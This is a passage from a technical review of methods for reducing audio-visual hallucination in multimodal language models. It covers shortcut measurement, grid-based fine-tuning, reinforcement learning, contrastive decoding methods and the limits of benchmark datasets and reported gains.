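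Suppose the question is "Is there a cello sound?" In one example, a cello is visible and audible, and in the other, a trumpet is. For each combination, Ma and Lin calculate a margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A positive margin means the model prefers "yes". The margins might be:

| | Cello heard | Trumpet heard |
|---|---|---|
| **Cello seen** | 4 | −1 |
| **Trumpet seen** | 1 | −4 |

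The audio effect is the average change in the margin when the sound changes and the image stays the same. The image effect is the reverse:

$$E_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(4-(-1)) + (1-(-4))\big] = 5, \qquad E_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(4-1) + (-1-(-4))\big] = 3.$$

The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A|+|E_V|} = \frac{3}{5+3} = 0.375.$$

The ideal index is 0 for a question about sound and 1 for a question about the picture. An index of 0.5 means that image and sound have equal influence.

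In this example, the model answers correctly in all four cases, since the margin is positive whenever the cello is audible. The image still has considerable influence. It makes the answer less certain when image and sound disagree, and might make it wrong if the cello were fainter. The index is therefore best read as a measure of influence rather than an error rate. Because it is a ratio, a model that barely responds to either input can have the same index as one that responds strongly to both.

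Ma and Lin applied the test to MUSIC-AVQA, a collection of questions about musical performances. The index on questions about sound was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.55 for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and 0.50 for HumanOmniV2, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with further training in reasoning. In all three models, the image influenced answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did.

### Repairing the shortcut with the same grid

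The grid can also supply training examples. In Ma and Lin's method, DMC-Repair, the correct answer for each combination comes from the example that supplied the input the question is about. For example, if the question is whether there is a cello sound, the answer is "yes" for both combinations with the cello's sound, whatever the image shows. When a question requires both inputs, such as whether the visible cello is always playing, Ma and Lin keep only the two original examples, because the correct answers for the swapped combinations are unknown.

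This design removes the shortcut that swapped clips create in an input pair. Each answer is correct for one matched and one mismatched combination, so detecting a mismatch does not help the model choose. Each image also appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so only the sound predicts the answer to a question about sound.

Let $s(y)$ be the average log-probability per token of answer $y$. The loss for one combination is

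$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - [s(y_{\text{correct}}) - s(y_{\text{wrong}})]\big).$$

In the cello example, the correct answer leads by at least 1 in every case, so the loss is zero. Training would leave the model unchanged and its index at 0.375. If the margin for a visible cello and an audible trumpet were +1 instead of −1, the model would wrongly prefer "yes" and the loss would be 2. The method trains the model to favour correct answers by a moderate lead, without pushing the index all the way to zero.

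Ma and Lin say that DMC-Repair needs no preference pairs. Nobody has to write or rank answers, because the correct and wrong answers both come from the existing dataset, and the method has no reference model. But its loss still compares a correct answer with a wrong one for the same input, much as training on an answer pair does. This comparison does not seem essential, because training only on the correct answers with an ordinary fine-tuning loss achieved 89% of the reduction in the index. Together with Chen, Chakka and colleagues' result, this suggests that how swapped clips are combined and labelled matters more than whether the loss uses preferences.

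### Results on sealed test data

Ma and Lin trained on 6,176 combinations, starting from a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that they had already fine-tuned to describe the picture and sound separately before answering. They set aside 257 groups of test questions, specified seven tests in advance, and opened the test questions only after they had finished all the models. The method passed all seven tests. This is stronger evidence than most studies of omni-modal hallucination offer, because Ma and Lin could not have adjusted the method to suit these questions.

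On questions about sound, the index fell by 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. Ma and Lin also had the models write full answers when image and sound conflicted. The share of answers that followed the sound, which they call audio-following, rose by 13.7 points, from about 43% to 57%. The repaired model still failed to follow the sound in more than two fifths of these cases, which is a less impressive result than the drop in the index.

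The gain was also uneven across individual answers. For 260 conflicting combinations in the development data, 84 answers switched towards the sound and 37 away from it.

To find out which parts of the design matter, Ma and Lin trained versions with one part removed. These runs used LoRA, which gave slightly better results than training the whole language model. The last column leaves out answers that the scoring program could not read as yes or no.

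| Training examples | Shortcut Index | Follows the sound | Follows the sound, readable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 42.8% | 43.0% |
| Full grid | 0.21 | 61.3% | 67.0% |
| Only one of the two swaps | 0.28 | 45.1% | 55.1% |
| Swapped examples labelled "mismatch" | 0.42 | 33.6% | 52.8% |
| One input removed instead of swapped | 0.40 | 43.8% | 51.1% |

Using only one of the two swaps kept about 80% of the reduction in the index but much less of the gain in written answers. Removing an input worked poorly, presumably because a missing image cannot conflict with the sound. When trained with "mismatch" labels, the model often replied that the image and sound did not match instead of answering the question.

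The choice of random seed made little difference. In four runs of the full method on the development data, the index fell by between 0.30 and 0.36.

### Transfer to other models and tests

Training on the same examples cut MiniCPM-o 2.6's index by about half. The repaired Qwen model also improved on AVQA, whose questions are about everyday sounds instead of music. The image effect there fell by 62%, and the share of answers that followed the sound rose from 44.4% to 62.5%.

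On AVHBench's questions about sounds, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 67.7% after the repair, and to 73.2% after further reinforcement learning. The model improved because it learned to report more of the real sounds, about half of which it had missed before, not because it hallucinated less. Perception accuracy rose from 49.1% to 61.7% and then 75.4%, while hallucination resistance, inferred from the published figures, fell from about 75% to 74% and then 71%.

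The low starting score also makes the gain look larger. Other groups measured between 66.7% and 77.4% for the original Qwen2.5-Omni on these questions, so Ma and Lin's first round of fine-tuning may have damaged an ability that the repair then restored. Ma and Lin do not report a score for the original model, and differences in prompts could also explain why their starting score is lower.

### Why reinforcement learning did not remove the shortcut

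Ma and Lin also tried to remove the shortcut with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and is trained to favour those with higher rewards. The usual rewards are for a correct answer in the right format. With ordinary clips, a model that identifies a cello from the image gets the same reward as one that identifies it from the sound.

They tested six variants, each for 1,000 steps:

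| Reward or data | Change in Shortcut Index |
|---|---|
| Correct answer and format only | +0.003 |
| The same, with grid examples added | −0.021 |
| Plus a graded score for the model's description of the input | +0.019 |
| Plus a score for how much the description helps another model answer | −0.002 |
| Plus a score for whether another model answers correctly from the description | +0.005 |
| Plus a yes-or-no verdict on the description | Inconclusive |

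By comparison, the repair lowered the index by 0.36 on the same development data. The graded score backfired because the judge rewarded descriptions of the picture about three times as often as descriptions of the sound, so the model learned to rely more on the picture.

A seventh idea, never used in training, was to reward the model only if its answer changed when the sound changed and stayed the same when the image changed. In a check of 179 prompts with four responses each, no response met this condition. Once the model had written its description and reasoning, the final answer depended mostly on that text, and replacing the sound or image had little effect.

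These runs were short, and a better reward might work, but they show that rewarding the model for describing the sound is not enough to make it use the sound. Reinforcement learning worked well after the repair. Over 8,274 steps, the index on the sealed data stayed the same, and the share of answers that followed the sound rose by another 9 points.

### Training models to notice a mismatch

DMC-Repair teaches a model to answer from the right input when picture and sound disagree, but not to point out the disagreement. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) train models to point it out. They compare current models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it.

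The test uses videos of falls, crashes and other accidents, where the picture strongly suggests a sound. The researchers move the soundtrack about two seconds earlier or later, silence it, or replace it. The table gives the share of edited clips that each model identified correctly.

| Model | Shifted | Silenced | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 13.7% | 19.0% | 4.9% |
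| Nemotron-3-Omni | 26.8% | 4.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.4% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 20.1% | 54.9% | 15.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 9.9% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

The results for silenced clips are clear evidence of hallucination. When asked to describe the audio, most models described sounds that did not exist, although the request implies that there is something to hear. The results for replaced soundtracks are harder to interpret. The models are asked only to describe what they see and hear, and the judge, a GPT model, counts an unclear answer as accepting that the soundtrack matches the video. A model that describes both correctly but does not mention the mismatch could therefore fail without hallucinating.

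Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni with ordinary fine-tuning followed by plain DPO. In one preference pair, the clip shows someone falling at about 5.0 seconds, but the impact is heard at about 3.1 seconds. The chosen answer gives both times, and the rejected answer gives the same time for both events. Other pairs use the same two answers for the original clip and its shifted version, but swap which answer is chosen. The model therefore cannot tell which answer is right from the picture alone, as in Ma and Lin's grid.

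Accuracy on timing rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. A model would get about the starting score by always answering that picture and sound are in sync, since they are in a third of the clips. Ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 73.9%, so DPO added the smaller part of the gain. On clips from another collection, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 56.4%. The DPO data also included pairs about ordinary videos, and scores on four general tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. But a version with only ordinary fine-tuning on a similar mixture fell from 69.2% to 43.8% on one of those tests, Video-MME.

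Training on timing barely helped the model with silenced or replaced soundtracks. Wen and colleagues had to add examples of those edits through ordinary fine-tuning, which brought the average gain across the three kinds of edit to 28 points. The model seems to need separate training for each problem: late, missing and wrong sounds. They did not test the model on AVHBench or CMM, so it is unknown whether learning to notice these edits also makes the model less likely to report a siren when it sees a silent police car.

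## Mitigation without preference pairs

Contrastive decoding and reinforcement learning are two alternatives to preference training. Contrastive decoding adjusts the model's word probabilities while it answers, without changing the model itself. Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores for its own answers instead of on fixed preference pairs.

### Contrastive decoding for images

Several of the researchers behind CMM published visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in 2024. At every step of an answer, VCD runs the model twice, once with the intact image $v$ and once with a noisy version $v'$. Let $\ell(y \mid v)$ be the logit of the next token $y$, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. VCD replaces it with

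$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v').$$

Suppose a photograph shows a white fire engine and the question is what colour it is. The language prior favours "red", with or without a clear image. The logits might be:

| Word | Intact image | Noisy image | VCD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| red | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| purple | −3.0 | −10.0 | 4.0 |

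Without VCD, the model answers "red". VCD raises "white" above "red" because the score for "white" depends on the image. But subtraction alone would give the highest score to "purple", even though the model assigns it a very low probability. VCD therefore excludes words that are much less likely than the top word for the intact image.

VCD is closely related to MoD-DPO. It raises the probability given the intact image to the power 1 + α, then divides by the probability given the noisy image raised to the power α. At the start of training, MoD-DPO's formula for the best model reduces to the same expression if all answers have equal rewards and corrupting the sound changes nothing. With the published settings, α would be 0.05/0.07, or about 0.71. Chaubey and colleagues object that contrastive decoding doesn't change the model's internal decision boundaries. That is true, but a user sees only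 the output, and correcting it at answering time can remove a hallucinated siren just as well.

### AVCD

With video and sound, a decoder also has to choose which input to degrade. Jung, Jang and Chung (2025), in *AVCD*, let the model's attention decide. Their method has four steps for each token:

1. The model predicts the token from the intact inputs. If it is confident, the method accepts the prediction and skips the rest.
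2. The method adds up the attention paid to text, picture and sound, averaged over the layers. The modality with the most attention counts as dominant.
3. It masks the most-attended tokens of the other two modalities, first separately and then together.
4. It contrasts the resulting predictions with the original one, which reduces the dominant modality's influence.

The second step may not distinguish well between questions. Selvakumar and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni directed most of its attention to text. If text nearly always counts as dominant, AVCD will degrade both picture and sound whether the question is about seeing a dog or hearing one.

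Jung and colleagues also use a questionable approximation. To contrast pictures without depending on the sound, they average the probabilities with intact and masked sound, but replace the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms. If masking the sound lowers a word's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the true average is 0.5, but the approximation gives 0.3. The two values are close only when masking the sound has little effect, and then there is also little to correct.

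Jung and colleagues report that AVCD raised accuracy on AVHBench by a relative 6% for VideoLLaMA2 and 11% for video-SALMONN. When other groups later tested AVCD, their results ranged from a loss of almost four points to a gain of more than nine, depending on the model and the setup.

### MAD's weights on one question

*MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first prompts the model with "To answer this question, which modality is needed (audio, video, or both)?" and uses its probabilities for the three options as the weights $r_A$, $r_V$ and $r_{AV}$. It then runs the model with both inputs, with each input alone, and with neither, and combines the four sets of logits with these weights. It approximates a missing input by degrading it.

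Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAD*, simplify the combination to a weighted sum:

$$\ell_{\text{MAD}} = (2+2\gamma r_{AV})\,\ell_{AV} + \big(1+\gamma(r_A-r_{AV})\big)\,\ell_A + \big(1+\gamma(r_V-r_{AV})\big)\,\ell_V - \gamma(r_A+r_V)\,\ell_{\text{neither}}.$$

Chung and colleagues set γ to 2.5. For the question of whether seagulls can be heard, their model assigned weights of 0.53 to audio, 0.22 to video and 0.25 to both. Suppose the clip shows seagulls but the soundtrack contains only waves. The table uses invented values for the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

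| Input | Margin | Weight in the sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 0.6 | 3.25 | 1.95 |
| Sound only | −2.0 | 1.70 | −3.40 |
| Picture only | 1.5 | 0.925 | 1.39 |
| Neither | 0.5 | −1.875 | −0.94 |
| Total | | | −1.00 |

MAD changes the model's answer from "yes" to "no", which is correct. With equal weights of one third, the total would be +0.87 and the answer would still be "yes". However, the picture-only run still favours "yes", although the question is about sound. If the margin for picture and sound together were 1.0 instead of 0.6, the total would be +0.3 and the model would still report seagulls.

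In Chung and colleagues' tests, MAD raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average over CMM's three dominance categories from 72.7% to 81.4%, and its average over AVHBench's two hallucination tasks from 76.9% to 81.6%. Question-specific weights account for only part of such gains. For VideoLLaMA2, equal weights raised the CMM average from 73.5% to 79.4%, and question-specific weights raised it to 81.3%. Chung and colleagues chose γ using 100 examples from each dataset, which may slightly favour their method.

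MAD can suppress a false description without supplying the right one. In one clip, a motorcycle stands with its engine off while someone mows grass nearby. Qwen2.5-Omni described the engine as revving. With MAD, its response was that it couldn't tell what the sound was.

### CAD, RED and CaRe

Three methods from autumn 2026 correct the prediction more selectively. CAD adds a conflict check to MAD, measuring how much the sound-only and picture-only predictions differ from each other and from the joint prediction. If the difference is large and a relevant single-input prediction is decisive, CAD moves weight from the joint run to the single-input runs. Deng and colleagues require a decisive prediction because disagreement can be useful. Of the CMM questions that Qwen2.5-Omni got wrong with either input alone, it answered 8.7% correctly when given both.

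Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (RED), use a simpler sum. The model first decides from the question alone what evidence it needs. If the answer is sound, RED adds the difference that sound makes to the prediction:

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid v,a) + \big[\log p(y \mid a) - \log p(y \mid \text{question only})\big].$$

Leaving aside a calibration step, the seagull margin becomes 0.6 + (−2.0 − 0.5) = −1.9. This calculation does not use the picture-only run. For a question about how picture and sound relate, RED instead adds the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain.

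CaRe, the method of Mi and colleagues, changes the model's internal activations when its answer from the combined inputs conflicts with its answer from the relevant input alone. In the last three layers, CaRe shifts the vector at the last prompt token towards its value in the single-input run, with a larger shift if the single-input answer is more decisive. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it does not directly apply to open descriptions.

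The table gives each group's results for its own method on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before and after.

| Method | CMM, visual dominance | CMM, audio dominance | AVHBench, sounds | AVHBench, visible things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 64.5% → 76.8% | 72.3% → 84.3% | 73.0% → 78.7% | 80.7% → 84.4% |
| CAD | 69.5% → 83.3% | 72.3% → 86.8% | 75.7% → 83.2% | 76.9% → 85.9% |
| RED | 69.5% → 86.0% | 71.5% → 88.8% | 73.4% → 85.5% | 80.3% → 84.0% |
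| CaRe | 69.3% → 82.0% | 71.8% → 89.8% | 67.6% → 80.9% | 74.1% → 85.1% |

CAD gained 14.1 points overall on these two CMM categories and 8.0 on AVHBench. Most of each gain comes from MAD, which gained 9.7 and 5.1 points in Deng and colleagues' own runs.

CaRe's gains on AVHBench are probably overstated. Its starting scores for Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o are identical to those Chen and colleagues published for OmniDPO, so Mi and colleagues may have taken them from there instead of measuring them in their own setup. The gains also seem too large given that CaRe intervenes only when the joint and single-input answers conflict. On such questions about sounds, the sound-only answer was right 54.2% of the time, so the joint answer must have been right the other 45.8%. CaRe was right 63.1% of the time, an improvement of 17 points over the joint answer. To produce the reported 13-point gain over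 all questions, the answers would have to conflict on about three quarters of them, but on CMM they conflicted on 21%.

RED has the best evidence that it does more than change how often a model answers yes. In tests by Ra and colleagues, it raised average perception accuracy from 78.8% to 84.7% and average hallucination resistance from 76.4% to 80.7%. Ra and colleagues also varied the threshold at which the unmodified model answers yes, and no threshold matched RED on both measures.

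A much simpler method worked almost as well as RED. When Ra and colleagues withheld whichever input Qwen2.5-Omni had judged irrelevant, the model scored 81.7% on AVHBench and 88.3% on all of CMM, compared with 81.9% and 89.2% with RED. Choosing the input by explicit cues in the question gave the same scores as RED. Words such as "hear" and "see" largely reveal which input to use in these tests, so a decoder can do well without learning to combine evidence. RED's advantage was clearer on a harder set of questions about musical performances, where it scored 40.5%, compared with 37.0% for withholding an input and 31.9% for the unmodified model.

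### Contrastive decoding against preference training

Chaubey and colleagues compared AVCD with trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. Averaged over AVHBench's three yes-or-no tasks, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 72.1% |
| Plain DPO | 74.5% |
| AVCD | 75.6% |
| OmniDPO loss | 75.9% |
| MoD-DPO++ | 80.4% |

AVCD, which requires no training, beats plain DPO and nearly matches OmniDPO, but it scores almost five points below MoD-DPO++. Chaubey and colleagues, who developed MoD-DPO++, ran this comparison, and their method's gain came mostly from the matching task.

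AVCD is also a weak example of contrastive decoding. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Deng and colleagues found that it left AVHBench accuracy unchanged at 76.1%, and Ra and colleagues measured a rise from 76.2% to 76.3%. In Ra and colleagues' tests, which include the matching task, MAD reached 79.8% and RED 81.9%. Both groups had an interest in AVCD doing badly, but they worked separately and their results agree closely. Mi and colleagues list a much larger rise, from 69.8% to 79.2%, but they may have taken their starting scores from Chen and colleagues.

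The stronger decoders gain about as much as MoD-DPO++ on the hallucination tasks. MoD-DPO++ added 6.0 points on sounds and 4.0 on visible things, MAD added 5.7 and 3.7, and RED added 12.1 and 3.7. The starting scores differ by up to four points, so these figures do not establish which method is best. Given these gains, AVCD's loss to MoD-DPO++ is not good evidence that preference training beats decoding in general. For deployment, the extra runs that decoding needs for every answer may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

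### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Ma and Lin tried against the shortcut, compares several of the model's answers to the same question. If answer $i$ receives the reward $R_i$, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If two of five answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.22 and each incorrect one about −0.82. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, while limiting the size of each step and penalising distance from a reference model. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the group provides almost no training signal.

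GRPO trains the model on its own answers, which avoids the problem of off-policy corrections, and nobody has to write rejected answers. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess from the picture gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the audio. As a result, ordinary GRPO left the Shortcut Index almost unchanged in Ma and Lin's experiments.

In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Omni with GRPO on questions about audio and achieved the best accuracy at the time on the MMAU and MMAR tests. They also tested models with and without the audio and traced much of the improvement to better reasoning about text. Training on a text-only dataset also improved performance on audio questions. Better reasoning can help a model rule out implausible options, for example, so a higher score on audio questions is weak evidence of better audio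 perception.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, found something similar for images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model without audio input, on geometry problems with the correct diagrams, blank images or random diagrams. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests, all with the correct images.

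| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| GRPO, correct images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| GRPO, blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| GRPO, random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |

With blank images, the smaller model kept about half of the gain and the larger one kept most of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few answers are correct because the model reasons soundly from the text without the diagram, and that GRPO reinforces this reasoning. Random images did better than correct ones, but the difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

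The larger model still depended on images after GRPO training. Replacing the test images with blanks lowered its score by 21.7 points before training and by 22.8 points after training with correct images. Zhang and colleagues showed that answer-based rewards can improve accuracy without improving perception. They did not count false statements about the images, so it is unclear whether hallucination rises or falls.

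### Rewards for using the right modality

*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) adds a loss to policy optimisation that ties each part of an answer to the modality behind it. The method first identifies the parts of an answer that mention visible or audible cues. It then compares the model's predictions at those words with full and partly masked inputs, and the loss encourages a large Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For example, if the model writes that a woman smiles but her voice trembles, masking the picture should change the prediction at "smiles", and masking the sound should change it at "trembles".

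This resembles MoD-DPO's sensitivity term, but it applies to individual words, so one answer can draw on both inputs. It directly addresses the gap in GRPO, because the extra loss penalises a model that infers the trembling voice from a sad face. However, a large divergence shows only that a claim depends on the sound, which the model may have misinterpreted.

### Omni-Reward

Another option is to replace the simple rule with a reward model that evaluates whole answers. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for training such models. The dataset contains preference pairs, but they train the reward model rather than the model that answers. About 248,000 pairs record general preferences, and another 69,000 include a written criterion for what makes an answer better, so that the reward model can learn to apply different criteria.

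Despite the name, the training data contain no audio. They cover text, answers about images, and generated images and video. About a third of the general pairs come from RLAIF-V, so the judge learns, among other things, to prefer answers with fewer hallucinations about images.

Jin and colleagues measure hallucination only through the hallucination category of VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of answers about images. Their better reward model chose the right answer 94.2% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the best rival judge. This shows that it can recognise errors about images, but the category does not cover sound, and Jin and colleagues did not use the reward model to train an answering model and then count that model's hallucinations.

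Their own benchmark does include answers about audio, but it has no separate score for hallucination. The reward model compares these answers using criteria that annotators wrote for each input. It scored 70.6% on them, up from 60.5% for MiniCPM-o 2.6, the model it was trained from. Training on text pairs alone gave 69.8%. Because the training data contained no audio, the reward model may have become better at comparing written answers without becoming better at checking them against the recording.

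## Limits of the datasets and of the reported gains

Most of the preference data for sound and video also comes from models, which wrote many of the answers from other models' descriptions of the clips. Training can therefore pass on errors in those descriptions. The reported gains also call for caution, because different groups testing the same model on the same questions report scores that differ by as much as ten points.

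### Errors in the labels

AVHBench gives a rough idea of how often automatic labels are wrong. Its questions came from a procedure much like the one used to make MoD-DPO's pairs, but people then checked them. One annotator reviewed the automatic answers, a second reviewed a version with deliberate errors in about 10% of them, and a third answered every question from scratch. The second annotator found nearly all the deliberate errors, and all three agreed on 94.4% of the questions. Kim and colleagues report that this process corrected about 20% of the answers, but they also call the automatic answers "fairly accurate", so the true error rate may be lower.

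Only GPT-4o checked MoD-DPO's data. About 9,850 of the 18,112 pairs are about whether something is visible or audible. If a fifth of those had wrong labels, almost 2,000 chosen answers would be false. The number could be lower, because GPT-4o is newer than the GPT-4 model that sorted AVHBench's objects. It could also be higher, because AVHBench started from captions written by people, whereas a model wrote MoD-DPO's descriptions of the sound.

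Under AVHBench's instructions, GPT-4 must treat an object in the caption as visible if the image tagger lists something similar, and as out of view otherwise. This rule makes it especially likely that visible objects will be labelled out of view, because the tagger can miss them. If it misses a parked car with its alarm on, the automatic answer to "Is the car visible in the video?" is no. The tagger can also list objects that aren't there. It listed a plane in one clip that had none, and the plane was included among the silent objects until an annotator removed it.

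All three terms of the OmniDPO loss reward the chosen answer, which Chen and colleagues assume is correct. If the description of the sound mentions singing in an instrumental piece, every term trains the model to report singing that is not in the audio. One bad description could also affect several pairs from the same video.

A model can still learn from training data with some wrong labels. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Video-LLaMA on unchecked questions, and with extra training on sound it reached 83.9% on questions about visible things. If 20% of the training labels were wrong, a model that copied them perfectly would agree with the corrected labels only 80% of the time. The model had apparently learned the general pattern and not just the errors.

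Even tests with human-labelled images contain errors. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) lists examples from POPE, including a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. In another image, people could not tell whether a table with a bag on it was a dining table. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated POPE's images in *RePOPE* and found more errors in some parts of the test than in others. The corrected labels noticeably changed the ranking of models.

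The uneven spread of label errors matters more than their total number. If 5% of all labels were wrong at random, a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to 9, but the better model would still lead. If the errors were mostly in questions labelled "no", a model that correctly reported objects that the labels missed would lose points relative to a more cautious one.

### What the clips leave out

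OmniDPO's clips come from MSR-VTT, ACPO's from VALOR, and MoD-DPO's from MSR-VTT, VALOR and AudioCaps. Clips in AudioCaps and VALOR last about ten seconds, and those in MSR-VTT rarely last more than thirty. These datasets therefore provide almost no training in tracking events across the scenes of a longer recording, such as a dog barking in one scene and sleeping in another.

The datasets provide little coverage of speech. MoD-DPO's yes-or-no questions can cover whether a man is making a sound, but not what he said or whether his words match the picture. AVHBench also leaves out the content of speech, so a gain on it is not evidence that a model would do better on SVHalluc's narrated cooking videos. The questions and captions are in English, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to other languages.

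Music is better covered in DMC-Repair, whose examples come from musical performances. Of the 42 possible answers in its training data, 22 are instruments.

Brief sounds are another gap. In one of Baid and colleagues' examples, a coin clinks while someone speaks, and neither the original model nor any trained version detects the coin. Captions often omit such sounds, so labels based on captions are unlikely to teach a model to detect them. Brief sounds also take up only a small part of the input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a clink lasting a tenth of a second would span two or three of the 250 audio tokens in a ten-second clip.

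Kim and colleagues add that VALOR and AudioCaps contain too many urban scenes and too few rural ones. A model could therefore learn a good deal about sirens and traffic but little about farm machinery.

### Overlap between training and test clips

AVHBench uses clips from the test splits of VALOR and AudioCaps. OmniDPO and DMC-Repair trained on clips from other collections, but about 55% of MoD-DPO's preference pairs came from the validation splits of VALOR and AudioCaps. These training clips should therefore be different from the clips in AVHBench, but they are of the same kind.

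Separate splits don't fully rule out overlap, because VALOR and AudioCaps both drew on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled YouTube clips. A validation clip in one could be a test clip in the other. Comparing the video identifiers would show whether any clips overlap. The same check would be useful for Chen, Chakka and colleagues' experiment, which used AudioSet clips directly.

Baid and colleagues trained ACPO on 5,000 VALOR clips but do not say which split they came from. The test split has only about 3,500 clips, so most of the 5,000 probably came from the training split. Ma and Lin were more careful, removing every question and media file in their own test before they built their training data.

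Similar questions are probably a bigger problem than shared clips. MoD-DPO and AVHBench use the same wording for their yes-or-no questions, the same five categories of objects and sounds, and the same image tagger. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows how much training on similar questions can inflate a score. Video-LLaMA made large gains on AVHBench, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in AVinstruct, another audio-visual dataset, rose only from 43.6% to 44.2%.

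One result suggests that practice on the tested tasks does not explain all of the reported gains. Chaubey and colleagues added training pairs about matching and about joint descriptions of picture and sound to MoD-DPO++. The average over AVHBench's three yes-or-no tasks, one of which is matching, stayed at about 80.4%, although losses on the other two tasks could have offset a gain on matching.

### Different scores for the same model

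Ma and Lin list the scores that five papers report for the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench's questions about sounds. For three of the papers, the published figures are also enough to calculate how often the model answered yes and its d′, which measures how well it told audible things from silent ones.

| Measured by | Accuracy | Yes answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baid and colleagues | 66.7% | 82% | 1.9 |
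| Chen and colleagues | 67.6% | 81% | 1.9 |
| Chen, Chakka and colleagues | 71.7% | – | – |
| Chung and colleagues | 73.0% | – | – |
| Chaubey and colleagues | 77.4% | 68% | 1.9 |

The three values of d′ are almost the same, so the model seems to have detected sounds equally well in all three set-ups. The gap of more than ten points comes from differences in how readily it answered yes, which a change of prompt could easily cause.

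On the questions about visible things, however, Chen and colleagues measured 74.1% and Chaubey and colleagues 84.2%, and d′ differs as well, at 1.45 and 2.11. The gap is similar for MiniCPM-o 2.6, at 74.7% and 83.4%, so the cause is probably something that affected both models, such as the number of video frames.

The number of video frames a model receives affects its accuracy. Baid and colleagues found that giving Video-LLaMA2 more frames lowered its accuracy on sounds from 76.8% to 74.0%. Groups also differ in how they prompt models and process the answers. Chaubey and colleagues search the reply for yes or no. Kim and colleagues sort unclear replies by hand and ask up to five times before counting an answer as wrong. Ma and Lin supply the soundtrack separately from the video and instruct the model to give a description and reasoning before its answer.

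The test itself gives reproducible results on questions about sounds, where three groups measured 74.0%, 74.2% and 75.1% for Video-LLaMA2. But two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether sound makes the same model worse at answering questions about the picture. Kim and colleagues measured 80.7% with the picture alone and 75.2% with both inputs, while Baid and colleagues measured 61.5% with the picture alone and 77.2% with both. They may have withheld the sound in different ways, for instance by removing it or by supplying silence.

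The disagreement is even larger on CMM. In the audio dominance category, Chen and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination resistance at 39.5%, while Chaubey and colleagues measured it at 80.7%. For MiniCPM-o, the figures were 34.5% and 76.4%. Perception accuracy differed by only seven points for Qwen2.5-Omni and two for MiniCPM-o, so a stronger tendency to answer yes cannot explain most of the gap.

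### Repeat tests of OmniDPO

Two groups have retested OmniDPO. Chaubey and colleagues applied its loss to their own preference pairs, and Baid and colleagues reimplemented it for Video-LLaMA2. The table shows AVHBench accuracy before and after training.

| Tested by | Model | Sounds | Visible things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.6% → 77.5% | 74.1% → 84.4% |
| Chaubey and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.4% → 80.8% | 84.2% → 85.3% |
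| Chen and colleagues | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 72.8% → 76.7% | 74.7% → 76.9% |
| Chaubey and colleagues | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 74.5% → 75.4% | 83.4% → 85.0% |
| Baid and colleagues | Video-LLaMA2 | 74.0% → 78.4% | – |

For Qwen2.5-Omni, the gains of about ten points shrank to 3.4 points for sounds and 1.2 points for visible things, the latter equivalent to only about 14 questions. OmniDPO improved accuracy in every test, but no other group obtained gains close to the original ones.

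The most likely reason OmniDPO's results differed between the two studies is that their models started from different points. Chaubey and colleagues' untrained model scored almost exactly the same as Chen and colleagues' trained one. On sounds, both models judged 1,087 of the 1,145 audible things correctly, and the trained model judged 688 of the 1,145 silent ones correctly, compared with 685 for the untrained model. OmniDPO seems to have corrected a bias towards answering yes that was much weaker in Chaubey and colleagues' set-up. Their untrained model answered yes only 43% of the time for visible things, so making it more cautious was more likely to hurt than help.

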